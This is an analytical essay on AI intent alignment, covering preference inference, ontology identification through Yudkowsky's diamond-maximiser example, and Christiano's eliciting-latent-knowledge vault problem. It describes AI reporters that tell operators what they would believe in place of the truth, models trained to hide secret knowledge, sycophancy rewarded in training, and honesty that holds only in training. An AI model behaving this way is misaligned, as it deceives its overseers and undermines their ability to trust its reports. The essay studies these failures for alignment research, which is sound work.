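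One reply is that this argument would also imply that simplicity is no guide in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but one could absurdly explain the same events by an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. The shortest way to write down that list may well use the real laws. Likewise, the shortest description of everything Alice does may use her real preferences and her real way of planning, so the sensible account could be the simplest one available even if it is very complex.

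That is a fair objection to the argument about length, but it is weaker against the example of the reversed Alice. Two extra minus signs add so little to a program that the choice of programming language could decide which version is shorter. In physics a double negation does no harm, because both versions predict the same events. An assistant, however, acts only on the reward function from the explanation, so with the sign reversed it would steer Alice away from everything she likes.

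Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would have to get these assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour.

Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same limit. Rawat and Rust calculate that 30 numbers describe the policy of a person with ten possible states and four actions, but describing her rewards, beliefs and discount factor takes 431. Many economists supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, the assumption that misled Alice's observer. Others use outside knowledge. In one study of professional tennis, researchers could safely assume that servers want to win the game, which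 let them work out what servers believed about where to aim.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) apply the idea to people who rate an AI's behaviour. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball when it was only hovering in front of it. An AI that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping and would not learn to hover.

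Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's belief about a video as a list of features, each with a strength. Her rating is the sum of each strength times how much she likes that feature. Suppose she believes that every video shows both a firm grasp and a gentle one, and rates them all 10. Firmness and gentleness are then worth 10 together, but she might care only about firmness or only about gentleness. Her rating of a video that she believes shows a firm, rough grasp would separate the two values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the videos vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and it requires the AI to know the evaluator's features or to have features that translate into them.

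A learner that suspects a gap can also ask about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. The method treats wide variation as a sign that she may not have been attending to something, and the robot tells her it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance. Alice would be harder to help this way because she always walks around unlocked buildings, and a robot that looks for variation would probably take her consistency for a deliberate choice.

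## An agent told to make diamonds discovers that atoms have parts

Alice's observer was wrong about what she knew, but the two shared concepts such as streets, doors and bakeries. In Yudkowsky's diamond example, the agent's own concepts change. He works through the example in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website he founded to explain questions in AI safety.

The agent's task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose this goal because it seems to avoid the difficulty of explaining human values to a machine. A programmer can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. Anyone who hopes to give an AI a goal like "make people happy" should first be able to give it this one.

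Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, like chemists in 1900. Their AI represents the world as a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's type as a number (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms it is bound to. The goal is then a rule for counting the type-6 atoms that are bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

Yudkowsky builds the rest of the agent from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it senses, favours the simpler ones, and drops those that predict wrongly. His variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes of indivisible atoms, so the counting rule works in all of them. For each possible action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain, weights each amount by the universe's probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

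Then an experiment reveals that atoms have nuclei. A human chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic cannot draw that conclusion, because no universe it considers has protons among its basic parts.

### Looking for the old atoms

The agent still has to explain the experiment. Yudkowsky thinks the simplest remaining explanation would be that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would conclude that everything it sees is simulated and that the only real carbon is outside the simulation. It would then try to maximise the amount of diamond there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what that would look like, but the agent would have no interest in the carbon around it.

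Suppose the programmers let the agent believe in nuclei but leave the counting rule unchanged. A universe of nuclei contains no type-6 atoms, so the rule returns zero there whatever the agent does. Say the agent is 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics and gives the giant computer the remaining one chance in a million. One plan would make a billion tonnes of ordinary diamond. Another would make none, but would lead to a single unit of diamond outside the giant computer if that computer exists. The first plan scores 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0. The second scores 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001, so the agent chooses it and behaves just as it would if it hadn't learned the right physics.

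More computing power would not help AIXI-atomic, which can already check hypotheses and plan ahead without limit. The problem is in the rule it uses to value outcomes, which better calculation would not change.

The programmers could go back to ordinary AIXI, whose programs include the correct physics. But the program that predicts best is arbitrary code, and nobody has a general method for reading the amount of diamond out of it. The programmers know the meaning only of its output, the predicted webcam signal. If they wrote the goal in terms of that signal, the agent could satisfy it by showing the webcam pictures of diamonds.

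The difficulty of finding "diamond" in the agent's model would probably come up well before the agent discovered any new physics. A realistic agent would not track the world atom by atom, and it might switch to a more efficient way of representing gemstones while it was still learning. The old counting rule would then no longer refer to anything in the model.

### Carrying a goal across

Yudkowsky calls what the chemist does utility rebinding. A utility function scores each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goal. Rebinding redefines the function's terms in a new ontology so that the agent keeps pursuing the same thing. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has even a candidate formula for doing this in general, but Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a method for very small models.

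He starts with an old ontology in which every state has a utility U, and a new ontology in which no state has one yet. He then looks for a translation φ from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state s is the utility of the old state that it translates into:

U_new(s) = U(φ(s))

If a new state translates partly into one old state and partly into another, its utility is the weighted average of theirs.

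To find φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. The method translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. If the translation is good, the result will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. A program starts from a random translation and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce the total mismatch.

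De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The first three columns below give his result, and the last applies the same translation to a different goal.

| New square | Translates into | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
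|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old square 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old square 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old square 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old square 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, as it should. The other goal, old square 3, is harder to translate because that square was both next to the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, square 4 is next to the right end and square 3 is two steps from the left end. The translation favours square 4, which is correct if the programmers wanted the agent to wait beside a door on the right, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from a socket on the left. The method cannot distinguish these purposes because it uses only how the squares connect and what the agent sees from them.

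Even in this tiny world, the translation is rough for the middle squares. In the new model, a step right from square 3 leads to square 4. Predicting this step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and square 5 about 50%.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and needs too much computation for large ontologies. His translation has 20 entries, but a world model with just 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. The program gave different answers from different starting points, so he kept the best of ten runs. He expects the two models to resemble each other because they describe the same reality. His two corridor models do, but a model based on atoms and one based on quantum fields may have much less in common.

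Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates easy rebindings from hard ones. If a law connects the old concept to the new one, as with heat and the motion of molecules, the agent can use that law to translate its goal. Rebinding is harder when an old concept covers several things that the new model distinguishes, as "pain" may cover different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. A goal may also turn out to refer to nothing, like an instruction to find the sister of someone who has none. Ordinary diamond becomes an easy case once somebody tells the agent that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and bases its goal on that description.

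### Replacing "diamond" with "what the operator wants"

The operator could be that somebody. AIXI-atomic is at best aligned on the de re reading, because its operator wants diamonds and it has a fixed aim that was supposed to pick them out. An AI with the de dicto aim has no counting rule of its own. It makes diamonds because its operator wants them, so when it learns about nuclei, it considers what she wants now. She wants the same hard, sparkling stones as yesterday and may not care what is inside them, so the AI can carry on. The de dicto reading avoids the problem for "diamond" and for anything else she might ask for.

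But the de dicto aim has its own terms, "operator" and "wants", and the AI has to find both in its world model. If the programmers had defined the operator by a list of atoms, new physics would break that definition too, but they would be unlikely to do this. A realistic AI would represent people at a higher level than atoms, and a discovery about particles need not change that representation.

More ordinary discoveries can disturb an AI's concept of its operator, though. Suppose an AI assumes that its operator is one person, whoever types into a certain account, and then learns that a shop owner and her manager share the account and disagree about what to stock. Here it can probably ask which of them is in charge.

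"Wants" is a more fragile concept than "diamond". A simple AI might model its operator as having a single ranking of outcomes. As it gets better at predicting her, it might replace that ranking with separate processes that produce, for example, her habits, her answers to questions, and her regrets. Perhaps none of these is what she wants. The AI's predictions have improved, but its goal still refers to a ranking that is no longer in its model.

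Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* lists "wanting and helping" among the concepts that may need rebinding, because people want different things at different times and experiments can expose circular preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no amount of observation will reveal her favourite drink. Christiano conceded that "what H wants" is a more problematic phrase than "trying".

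Read strictly, I don't see how his definition could count the loss of "operator" or "wants" as a competence failure. An AI whose goal no longer refers to anything its operator wants has stopped trying to do what she wants, just as AIXI-atomic has stopped trying to make diamonds out of the carbon around it. Either the AI would then be unaligned, or the question of whether it is aligned would be meaningless, as Christiano says it may be for an assistant that cannot tell who H is.

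A partial loss is harder to classify. The AI might settle on something close to what the operator wants, such as whatever she says yes to. If it would treat her complaints as evidence that it chose the wrong thing, it is plausibly still trying to do what she wants and has made an honest mistake. If it would only look for better ways to get her to say yes, it has a different goal.

### Asking the programmers

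An AI that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but it may not know where to find them, as in Yudkowsky's example of programmers made of carbon atoms. This leads to a regress, because the AI settles doubtful reinterpretations by asking a programmer, but has to reinterpret "programmer" before it can ask one.

An AI that loses track of what "diamond" refers to can still accept a correction from its programmers. Losing track of who its programmers are would be worse, because asking them is supposed to be the remedy for misreadings in general, and the AI may not recognise a correction when it gets one.

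A commenter on the Arbital page gives the best reply. The commenter doubts that anyone would teach an AI what a programmer is by picking out an object in a hand-built model of the world. The AI would more likely learn the word from experience, as part of learning a language, and it could use the same mechanism to relearn it under the new physics. It might not even need to, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would probably adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter thinks the problem comes from the toy example, in which diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition in by hand.

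This account of how an AI would find its programmers seems right to me. An AI that exchanges messages with its operator every day doesn't need a theory of matter to continue the conversation. A child who learns at school that people consist of cells can still find her mother at the gate. The conversation is also evidence about physics, since a theory in which the person who keeps answering couldn't exist is probably wrong.

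Christiano's proposal in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* relies even less on definitions. His agent, Arthur, takes whichever action he expects his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after considering it at length. In one version, Arthur has no description of Hugh and learns to predict ratings only from examples. If he is clever enough, he works out that the ratings are whatever Hugh will enter. One of Christiano's three big concerns about the idea is whether examples are enough or whether such agents already need a shared vocabulary with their programmers. He is cautiously optimistic that examples will do.

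Even when an AI can communicate with its operator, there is some doubt about who or what it is communicating with. The messages it receives come from its operator, but they also come from her account, her keyboard and anyone who has her password. As long as these always occur together, past conversations fit all of them equally well, and a more detailed world model gives the AI more candidates. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might identify its programmers as the agents who caused its code to exist. He also considers defining its questions to them in terms of sense data. That may bring back the webcam problem, because the AI could then accept the right signals from the wrong source. Defining the questions in terms of the outside world brings back the ontology problem. An AI that guards a vault faces a similar choice when it reports on what is inside.

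The reply also assumes that the AI's goal uses the concept it has learned. The agent that believed in nuclei understood modern chemistry but kept counting atoms by the old definition. An AI might also talk sensibly about its programmers while its goal relied on an outdated concept of them. Its designers would have to connect the goal to the concept that the AI keeps up to date. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks the diamond example is a strange way to describe it.

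### When no fact settles the new meaning

Suppose the AI now identifies carbon atoms by their six protons and can still talk to its operator. It then comes across carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Do diamonds made from it count?

Chemists faced a similar question in the 1910s, when they discovered that atoms of one element can differ in weight. Scerri, in *What is an element*, recounts that some chemists took these variants, called isotopes, for new elements, while others, such as Kasimir Fajans, thought the periodic system might not survive. Ruthenberg (2009), in *Paneth, Kant, and the philosophy of chemistry*, describes how Friedrich Paneth responded in 1916. Paneth imagined two samples of lead with atomic weights of 206.0 and 207.2. If any difference in weight made a different element, mixing the samples in equal parts would make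 a third element, with a weight of 206.6, and changing the proportions would make any number of others.

Paneth proposed that two samples are the same element if no chemical means can separate them once mixed. In 1921 and 1923, the German and international committees responsible for the question instead defined an element by the number of protons in its atoms.

Chemists discovered that isotopes of an element behave almost identically in reactions, and they chose to classify atoms by that behaviour instead of by weight because it suited the needs of chemistry. The operator's needs may be different. She may be happy to count carbon-14 as carbon if she makes drill bits, but not if she promises customers that their diamonds will last forever, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

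Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about it as we care about people. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can use the word "person" without difficulty. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and lack recursive language, but they can plan and feel empathy. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter.

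Now suppose that an AI whose goal is to protect people learns that minds have parts, and rebinds "person" to brains with certain parts and abilities. The new definition will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, so the AI will have answered a moral question while updating its model, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it excludes chimpanzees, it may not have overlooked any fact about them.

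*Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital, proposes a default for such changes, which is that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should value Y as you valued X. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the motion of particles. They might go on valuing warmth, now understood as moving particles, or they might stop caring about it because it isn't a basic feature of the universe. Both attitudes are consistent, but the essay recommends the first as more sensible, explicitly as a claim about what people should do. The default gives no clear answer if they had always thought of a fire and a chilli pepper as warm in the same way, because they would then have to decide whether to value one kind of warmth or both.

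Often there is still a fact for the AI to discover, namely what the operator would say if she thought about it. If she would reject carbon-14 as soon as she heard that it decays, an AI that makes her a carbon-14 diamond has misread her in the ordinary way. But her view of chimpanzees might depend on which book she read first. In that case, she may have no settled view for the AI to predict, and by choosing an answer it would be deciding for her.

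The AI might still be at fault for not asking its operator. She can have no view on whether chimpanzees are persons and still be sure that she wants a say before an AI adopts one for her. Failing to consult her could then be a competence failure, even though neither reading of "person" was mistaken.

This affects only part of the rebinding problem. The stones in jewellers' windows are diamonds by any definition the operator would recognise. Yudkowsky suggests separating the edge cases from the more formal question of how an agent should redefine carbon if it had only one isotope.

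### Putting the four questions to the agent

For the diamond example, the answers depend on what the AI is aiming at and which of its concepts has changed.

| Question | AIXI-atomic | De dicto AI that has to rebind "diamond" | De dicto AI that has to rebind "wants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would information about the operator remove the error? | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Can the AI represent what was meant? | Not in a form its goal can use | Yes | Perhaps not |
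| Would more capability alone remove the error? | No | Yes, if it includes asking | No, and it may cause the error |
| Is there a fact that makes the reading wrong? | Yes, for ordinary diamonds | Yes, except in some edge cases | Sometimes |

The middle column is similar to the fruit errand, and "competence failure" is a good name for a mistake there. AIXI-atomic is very different, but it doesn't count against Christiano's classification, because its aim never referred to the operator and so it was never aligned on the de dicto reading.

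The diamond example raises a problem for OpenAI's test for Codex, which depends on whether a model can tell what the user wants. AIXI-atomic cannot consider a universe in which nuclei are real, so it would probably not count as misaligned under the test. The version that believes in nuclei would count as misaligned, because it could recognise the operator's diamonds and make more of them but does something else. Yet both agents would take the same actions for the same reason, which is that their goal gives no value to anything made of nuclei.

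The last column is the hardest to describe as a competence failure. An AI that has replaced "what she wants" with a detailed account of its operator's habits, answers and regrets may already know more about her than she does. Further study would make that account more accurate, but it might not show whether the AI should act on her habits, her answers or her regrets when they conflict.

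## An AI guarding a vault must answer questions in human concepts

An operator's wishes may be unclear, but whether her diamond is still in its vault is a matter of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how she could get an AI that already knows this fact to tell her. Latent knowledge is knowledge that an AI uses in its calculations but doesn't show in its output.

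In the thought experiment, an AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery. The operator can watch the diamond through a camera but can't follow what the machinery is doing. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose videos they like.

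Some of these actions keep thieves out. Others might swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted videos look equally good, so the operator can't tell which plan to prefer. She could install more cameras, but the AI might then find plans that get around those too, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an arms race between people and their own AI.

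Their alternative is to ask the AI. To predict what a rigged camera will show, the predictor has to keep track of the rigging in some form. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second part of the AI that can access the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't judge.

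### Two reporters with the same score

The person watching has a mental variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and works out which value of the human variables fits. A human simulator ignores the points, works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

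| What happens | What the camera shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber clumsily holds a photo up to the lens | A crooked photo | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

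Both reporters get a perfect score on the first three rows, so the labels don't favour the direct translator. A few wrong labels would favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a good fake fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator's correct answers on those 20 videos are scored as errors.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible training score will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't favor some equally capable AIs over others.

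One of their examples is an AI trained to spot faulty code using an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The AI may learn to predict which code works or which code she would approve, and the two predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for her to notice. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad result is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internals rather than only its behaviour.

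### When the best model has no "diamond"

Christiano and colleagues propose a training method, then look for a possible world where it fails. They first try to get better labels by having one person run the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the videos, and then label the videos herself. If the camera has a hundred software flaws, the viewer probably won't check for the one the first person used. But a reporter could get these labels right by simulating an unusually thorough human who checks for all hundred. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

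AI assistants might teach people the physics they don't know. However, gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to its numbers, may find useful patterns with much less computation than research that people can follow would need. So suppose people could skip the research and adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos.

That model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict very well what the camera will show, but they might no longer know how to label a video. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. We could watch the program run, but we would still have to find ourselves in it. The researchers think the right match between the model and human concepts might be obvious once somebody found it, but they could not describe how to recognise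 it in every possible model.

They distinguish three kinds of ontology mismatch:

- **Lower-level:** The AI's model consists of atoms where people think of solid objects, as in the diamond-making example. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful picture but don't think it is very likely.
- **Higher-level:** The AI uses abstractions that people lack and skips details that matter to them. It might predict the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or prefers.
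- **Messy:** The AI's way of thinking is neither higher nor lower than the human one, and may have no short explanation. This worries them most. People can recognise some of the structures inside a large language model, but much of what happens there remains obscure.

The higher-level kind bears most directly on intent alignment, because what the AI skips could include its operator's wishes.

### Ability to translate and training to translate

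Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question and knows that its answer is clearly wrong, so an AI that can't answer because it lacks the concept of a diamond doesn't qualify. If the AI can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what they mean by "diamond", that is enough to show that it understands. If it correctly predicts the visible effects of a theft while denying that the theft happened, that suggests it knows its answer is wrong.

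A physicist can think of a table as quantum fields and still say where to put the plates. An AI clever enough to discover a strange physics could probably make a similar translation if it had a reason to, but training may not give it one.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, and the reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. The fake may have fooled the predictor too, so the AI doesn't know about the theft. Or the predictor may have tracked the theft, but the AI can't connect what it tracked to the word "diamond". Or the AI may be able to make that connection but have learned to give the answer people would give. The operator gets the same "yes" in all three cases, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the AI lacked the knowledge, the ability to translate it into human concepts, or the training to report it.

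Designers could hide a scale under the pedestal and reward answers that match its reading. If the reporter improved after a few examples, it probably had the ability all along. However, it might have learned only to predict the scale's reading, which a robber can keep unchanged by leaving a fake of the right weight.

The operator could also explain what she meant. An assistant that honestly thought she wanted to hear her own opinion would change its answers once she said she wanted the truth. A human simulator would still answer with what she would believe after watching the video, which is that the diamond is there.

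A reporter that cannot translate may be trying to answer her and failing, which is a competence failure in Christiano's sense. A human simulator that could have translated is pursuing a different goal. Under OpenAI's test for Codex, it would count as misaligned because it could have answered "no" and could tell that she wanted that answer. Friedl and colleagues similarly say that when an AI remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there, this is "not just a capability failure".

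The ontology mismatch still matters because it affects which reporter the AI learns in training. Designers might penalise complexity to favour the direct translator, since it needs only a kind of dictionary, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If so, with a large enough predictor the simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it instead.

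Penalising slow answers can also fail. Suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the operator is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter trained with this penalty can save time by answering at that point that the diamond is safe.

### Why the problem might be smaller than it looks

Some people are optimistic that a capable AI will find translation easy and that training on questions people can judge will be enough. Others expect the problem to arise only with superintelligent AI, by which time weaker AIs may have helped solve it.

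Language models give the optimists some support, because they learn many human concepts from human writing. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. A method that used no human labels got 80% right, as good as training on the correct answers, while human annotators got about 60%. The model could evidently do this task better than the human annotators, and researchers could bring out that ability without teaching it.

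The same method failed when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. A language model can easily tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with whether the word appeared. So the method missed the concept the researchers meant, even though the model had it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in more realistic tasks. They tested methods that use either no labels or only labels for easier questions. In one task, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This mention cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while changing a solution's grammatical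 tense usually made a difference of no more than two points.

In another task, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. For all but one type of method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This looks like a misreading of the question, but the prompt was clear, and the fault may lie in how the methods extract answers from the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people need these methods most when they can't check the answers.

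So the optimists may be right that translation is easy for a capable AI once training rewards it, but it is hard to reward translation on questions whose answers nobody can check.

#### Asking only clear questions

Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem by asking only for what they call narrow elicitation. The AI has to answer questions that already mean something to people and have a clear answer, but it doesn't have to settle borderline cases or explain new concepts.

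"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a chair that persists over time. Someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. If a stranger has swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI would clearly be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the original chair. It would also be wrong if the stranger had replaced the chair piece by piece, though people might then disagree about whether it is the same chair. Similarly, if the atoms in an operator's diamond were replaced with carbon-14 overnight, she could learn that something had happened to it before anyone decided whether it still counts as her diamond.

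Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can work out later what they want. An operator could ask factual questions about possible versions of herself tomorrow, such as whether she missed a meal, and choose the version she most trusts to make the next choice. That version would choose another, and so on. The AI would still have to predict these versions' choices, but it would not need a complete definition of what she wants.

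This works less well when the human concept is itself faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. They would like the AI to say there was miasma at a party where ten guests caught flu, because something real lies behind what people call miasma. But they don't treat the case as a fair test, because the concept is too vague. The concept of "what she wants" may be similarly vague, closer to miasma than to diamond.

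#### Beliefs or truth

One can also argue that finding out the true state of the vault is not part of intent alignment. To judge what an AI is trying to do, the operator needs to know what the AI believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. If a fake fools both the operator and the AI, the AI has made an ordinary mistake.

This is a good point, and the 2021 problem already allows for it, since a reporter fails only when it gives an answer that the AI knows to be worse. Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between honesty (reporting one's best guess) and truthfulness (being right). But designers usually can't see an AI's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them, and instead reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. Even if an operator cares only about what the AI believes, and not whether it is right about the world, the reporter still has to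 translate those beliefs into concepts she understands.

### Results since 2021

In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works no matter how training shapes an AI's mind. He and his colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, but found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals it described. One idea was to penalise reporters that change their answer abruptly when the world has barely changed. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until the move fits between two frames. A human simulator would suddenly switch from "no" to "yes", while a direct translator would keep answering "no". But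 if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" could be a tiny change in the predictor yet represent a huge change in the world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly too.

More recent work has had some success at extracting knowledge that language models don't reveal in their answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as that the user is female, but deny knowing it. Writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue was the most effective way to help an auditor uncover the secret. The method in *MechELK* (2026) examines a model's internal representations. It found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

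Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make honesty easier to learn by telling a model during training how easily its evaluator could be swayed. The model had to judge a user's answers to one-digit addition problems, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all. It then accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such descriptions. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

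These experiments concern facts that people can easily put into words, such as a user's gender or the sum of two digits, so we learn more from them about getting an AI to report what it knows than about matching foreign concepts to human ones. Friedl and colleagues also set the mismatch aside by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something that has no counterpart in the AI's world model.

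Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do in training, and to use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere. Such an explanation might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

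### Putting the four questions to the reporter

A human simulator answers by working out what the operator would believe, so learning more about her makes it better at repeating her mistakes. Unlike the fruit assistant, a human simulator that knows her perfectly will still tell her that the diamond is safe whenever she would think so, even if she is wrong.

The AI can represent what she meant, because the thought experiment assumes that it understands the question. Its answer is also factually wrong, because the diamond is in a robber's bag. In these two respects, the vault case is more like the fruit errand than the case of an AI that has lost the concept of "wants".

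More capability alone would not remove the error and could make it worse. A more capable AI can find better fakes, and its larger world model may be harder to translate directly into human concepts. If the AI's only problem is that it can't yet connect its own concepts to "diamond", more capability may well solve that problem, and "competence failure" is a fair name for it until then. But once the AI can make the connection, its answers still depend on whether training rewarded it for telling the operator what it knows or what she would believe anyway.

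## Two accurate predictors describe the same world with different concepts

The trouble in the vault started because the AI's model might contain nothing like the human concept of a diamond. How likely that is depends on whether accurate models of the same world tend to develop the same concepts. If they do, an AI will come to share its operator's concepts as it gets better at prediction. Misreadings caused by odd concepts would then be temporary, and "competence failure" would be a good name for them. Otherwise, an AI might predict everything its operator does and still use concepts she wouldn't recognise.

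Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal parts, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with this problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet people share concepts to a remarkable degree. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do if they had to consider every possible way of dividing up a scene. Wentworth and Lorell ask what a concept must be like for its owner to be sure that another accurate mind's model contains it in some form.

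### Concepts that show up in two places

Suppose an operator and an AI both predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything that could happen there. Each uses hidden variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, to explain what happens. Call one of these variables Λ.

Λ mediates between the two parts if it accounts for everything that links them. For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other:

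P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ is redundant if each part is enough on its own to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is one, at least approximately. The temperature is redundant because a measurement in any corner gives the same value. It also mediates, because once someone knows the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one corner give no further information about those in a distant corner.

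Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the AI's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ and the operator's variable is redundant, the AI's variable determines the operator's. Once the value of the AI's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But the operator's variable can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Two independent results can always match only if neither varies, so the operator's variable is fixed too.

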